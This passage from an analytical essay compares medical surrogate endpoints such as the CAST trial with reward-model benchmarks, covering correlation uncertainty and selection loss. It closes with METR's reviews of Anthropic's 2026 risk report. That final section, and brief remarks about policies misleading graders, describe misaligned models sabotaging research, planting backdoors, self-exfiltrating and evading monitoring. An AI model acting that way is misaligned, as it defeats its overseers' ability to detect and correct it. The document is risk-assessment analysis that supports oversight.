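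The best-known failure of a surrogate was exposed by the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which ran in 27 centers between 1986 and 1989. Heart attack survivors with frequent irregular heartbeats were more likely to die than other survivors, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed the irregular beats, expecting them to save lives. CAST compared such drugs with placebos. It enrolled only patients in whom a drug had already suppressed the beats in a preliminary phase, so by the surrogate measure, the treatment had worked in every patient enrolled.

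Two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, increased the risk of death. After an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients who took one of them had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 who took a placebo (3.5%). That is roughly one extra death for every 21 patients treated. The drugs could provoke dangerous heart rhythms, which counting the milder irregular beats didn't reveal.

The doctors had relied on an association across patients between irregular heartbeats and death. But heart damage can cause both, in which case stopping the irregular beats may not prevent death. To choose a drug, doctors need the association across trials, which shows whether treatments that reduce the surrogate more also reduce deaths more. *Uncertainty in the Bayesian meta-analysis of normally distributed surrogate endpoints* explains that researchers need to establish both associations. Each trial supplies only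 one data point for the association across trials, however many patients it enrolls.

For reward models, adding test pairs can't make up for having too few trained policies, just as adding patients to a trial can't make up for having too few trials.

Statisticians have also tried to measure how much of a treatment's effect a surrogate explains. According to *Validation of a Longitudinal Marker as a Surrogate Using Mediation Analysis*, Freedman and colleagues proposed this soon after Prentice's paper. The usual calculation is

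proportion explained = 1 − (effect after adjusting for the surrogate / total effect)

The 84% that Srinivasan and colleagues reported for teams of agents on the sepsis task comes from the same calculation. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* warns that adjusting for a surrogate isn't the same as controlling it in an experiment, because a common cause may affect both the surrogate and the outcome. It also describes the "surrogate paradox", in which a treatment improves the surrogate, and better surrogate values are associated with better outcomes, but the treatment still does harm.

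Prentice's criteria are hard to apply directly. *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* notes that a single trial usually has too little statistical power to confirm the last criterion, and *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* calls the criteria "of limited usefulness in practice". They are still a good way to find the weak point in an argument that relies on a component metric. Usually, the weak point is that the component can affect the outcome in ways the metric doesn't capture.

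The analogy is too optimistic in some respects. A policy in training moves toward whatever its reward model overrates, whereas a patient's heart doesn't learn to produce better readings on a monitor. A component metric can therefore stop being a good guide partway through a single training run. The outcome in an AI experiment is also harder to measure than deaths, since it is often a grade from another language model, which the policy may have learned to mislead. Language models and training methods change within months, so a metric's validation goes out of date faster than it would for a type of drug.

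AI researchers can check outcomes much more easily than medical researchers, though. They can start two training runs from identical copies of a model, change only the reward model and compare the results without harming patients. CAST took about three years, while many of the training runs in the earlier sections probably took days, so the time required is a weaker excuse for never checking the outcome.

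### How little nine training runs can show

The correlation of 0.77 between accuracy and human votes, from Frick and colleagues, is one of the better validations in the field. It rests on nine policies. To see how uncertain it is, we can use Fisher's transformation,

z = ½ × ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

which turns a correlation r into a number with an approximately normal sampling error of 1/√(n − 3). For r = 0.77 and n = 9, z is 1.02 and the standard error is 0.41. The 95% interval for z is 1.02 ± 0.80, and converting its ends back gives correlations from 0.22 to 0.95. The true relationship could be nearly perfect or nearly useless. If a team wanted the lower end to be at least 0.6, it would need about 39 policies with the same observed correlation.

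The table gives the same calculation for RewardBench 2.

| Outcome | Reward models | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 result | 113 | 0.87 | 0.82 to 0.91 |
| Result after PPO | 17 | 0.72 | 0.37 to 0.89 |
| Result after PPO, without the three trained on flipped labels | 14 | −0.72 | −0.90 to −0.31 |

The best-of-16 correlation is strong enough to rely on, at least for similar language models. The two PPO intervals don't overlap, although 14 of the same training runs were used to calculate both. Fisher's formula assumes that the reward models are a random sample from one population, and these aren't. They fall into groups that differ in lineage and label quality, and the correlation depends mostly on which groups the researchers include. The interval doesn't account for that choice, so even a narrow one can be misleading.

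A single component can also have a large effect on the correlation. Frick and colleagues published each reward model's average accuracy on questions with checkable answers. Across the nine policies, these averages correlate with the human ratings at about 0.60. Without the best reward model, the correlation drops to about 0.33.

### Restricted range

Correlation usually falls when the candidates are similar. Suppose a straight line relates the metric to the outcome, with equal scatter everywhere. If the candidates' scores have only a share u of the original standard deviation, the correlation becomes

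r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

A correlation of 0.87 drops to 0.66 if the candidates have half the original spread, and to 0.40 if they have a quarter of it. The metric's errors stay the same size, but the differences between candidates are smaller.

This may partly explain why RewardBench did so badly in the human vote experiment. A team should therefore look for a correlation measured among components about as good as those on its shortlist.

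### What it costs to pick the winner

A better question for most teams is how much they would lose by choosing the component with the highest score. We can express this loss as a share of the possible improvement:

loss = (best outcome − outcome of the top-scored component) / (best outcome − starting outcome)

Three of the reported experiments give very different answers.

| Experiment | Correlation | Starting outcome | Top-scored component | Best component | Loss |
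|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frick and colleagues, human votes | 0.77 | 1178 | 1216 | 1216 | 0% |
| Malik and colleagues, PPO | 0.72 | 54.1 | 54.5 | 60.7 | 94% |
| *Personalized RewardBench*, PPO | 0.37 | 0.136 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0% |

The first two correlations are almost the same, but one team would have lost nothing and the other nearly everything. The lowest correlation (a Spearman correlation, unlike the other two) also came with no loss.

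A single pick can be lucky, however. Choosing at random would find the best of nine reward models one time in nine, and the margins of error for the two highest-rated policies in the first row overlap, so the winner may not be the best. Repeating the choice within each of the 84 possible groups of three reward models gives a more stable estimate. Suppose a team picks from each group by accuracy on checkable questions, another measure that ranks the eventual winner first. The resulting policies have an average rating of 1199, compared with 1190 for a random pick and 1206 for the best in each group. Picking by accuracy therefore achieves a little over half of the possible gain over a random pick. The calculation requires no new training runs, and researchers who validate a benchmark could easily report it next to the correlation.

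### Cheaper tests between the part and the whole

A team that can't afford a full training run for each candidate has several options between that and a benchmark.

**Best-of-n sampling** needs the least compute, because the language model writes its answers once and every reward model scores the same set. Frick and colleagues built a test with 32 answers to each prompt. They mostly dropped prompts where fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the answers were correct, since the choice of answer matters little there. They plotted the true quality of the selected answer as the number of answers rose from 1 to 32. On coding problems, many reward models' curves rose and then fell, so comparing each curve's peak with its end can give an early warning of overoptimization.

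Answers from the policy that the team is about to train also show how widely the reward model spreads its scores on that policy's outputs. But these curves predicted the human votes less well than simple accuracy did. Frick and colleagues suggest that the curves may be more useful for training methods that are more prone to overoptimization than DPO. Best-of-n also did not reveal the lineage problem in RewardBench 2.

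**A short training run** can reveal problems that don't appear on a fixed set of answers, such as a policy that hardly learns, but it can't show what happens later. A team that had stopped Beigi and colleagues' coding run after 100 steps would have seen the model at its best and missed the collapse. The early ranking of reward model edits in Wang and colleagues' main experiment also reversed later in training. Short runs are therefore better for eliminating candidates than for choosing among the rest.

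A run with a smaller model needs less compute, but the smaller model may respond differently to the same reward model. One of the reward models that Shang and colleagues tested improved the larger Llama policy but badly damaged the smaller one. A trial on the smaller policy would have wrongly predicted severe damage to the larger one.

These tests work best when run from quickest to slowest. An eight-minute benchmark can rule out the worst of twenty reward models, best-of-n on the policy's own answers can narrow the rest to three or four, and short training runs can show which of those fail. The last one or two still need a full training run, then an evaluation not used in training and a look at the outputs, which is how Liu and colleagues caught their policy misleading its graders.

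### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe through misalignment, so nobody can check which component metrics would have predicted one. Developers who want to estimate the risk have to argue from tests of the parts, the whole model's abilities and experience with its use.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is the most detailed example. The 186-page report assesses the company's models as of July 15, including Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable model that Anthropic used only internally. One section covers the risk that a misaligned model could use its access within an organization to cause catastrophic harm, for example by sabotaging safety research, hiding backdoors in code or copying itself to outside computers. Anthropic rated this risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report in February, though it thought the evidence could still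 plausibly support the earlier rating.

The argument depends heavily on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to get around oversight on purpose. If that is wrong, a lack of observed sabotage is much weaker evidence. For most harm from internal use, Anthropic adds four further claims: a misaligned model would probably make several attempts, some would happen where the company monitors activity, the monitoring would detect at least one, and staff would then act in time. If, for illustration, each claim had a 90% chance of holding given the ones before it, all four would hold only 66% of the time. A good test result for the monitoring system can't settle the question because it covers only one of the four claims.

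METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, published its assessment in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples in the internal version made the monitoring look weaker than the public evidence had suggested.

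The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but Jurkovic and colleagues say that the company redacted nothing and that they changed none of their own conclusions.

METR had previously accepted conclusions that Anthropic's case did not establish by itself, because evidence from the complete model also supported them. In March, METR (2026) reviewed the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that it was very low, but it would have been less confident without several weeks of public use free of major incidents. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report about models automating research and development. It found the evidence inadequate, partly because Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a negative one. It still agreed that the risk was very low, because its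 own tests of the model and the absence of public reports of such automation supported that conclusion.

Scores on the parts call for caution. Ajeya Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to do well on them. A safeguard can also fail for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) says that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier that it hadn't noticed earlier, and that this gap worsened its rating for one category of chemical and biological risk. Testing the classifier on a fixed dataset would not have revealed the gap.

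Anthropic acknowledges much of this. It says that models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, that they might recognize evaluations more often than it thinks, and that their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. It maintains that the risk was low despite these uncertainties.

METR's reason for agreeing is stronger, because a model that lacks the ability to carry out a complicated sabotage plan can't do so whatever its intentions, whereas good behavior in tests doesn't show that a capable model would behave well elsewhere. METR's reasoning assumes that the model isn't hiding its abilities, and it gets weaker as models improve. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed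 Anthropic's early warning threshold.
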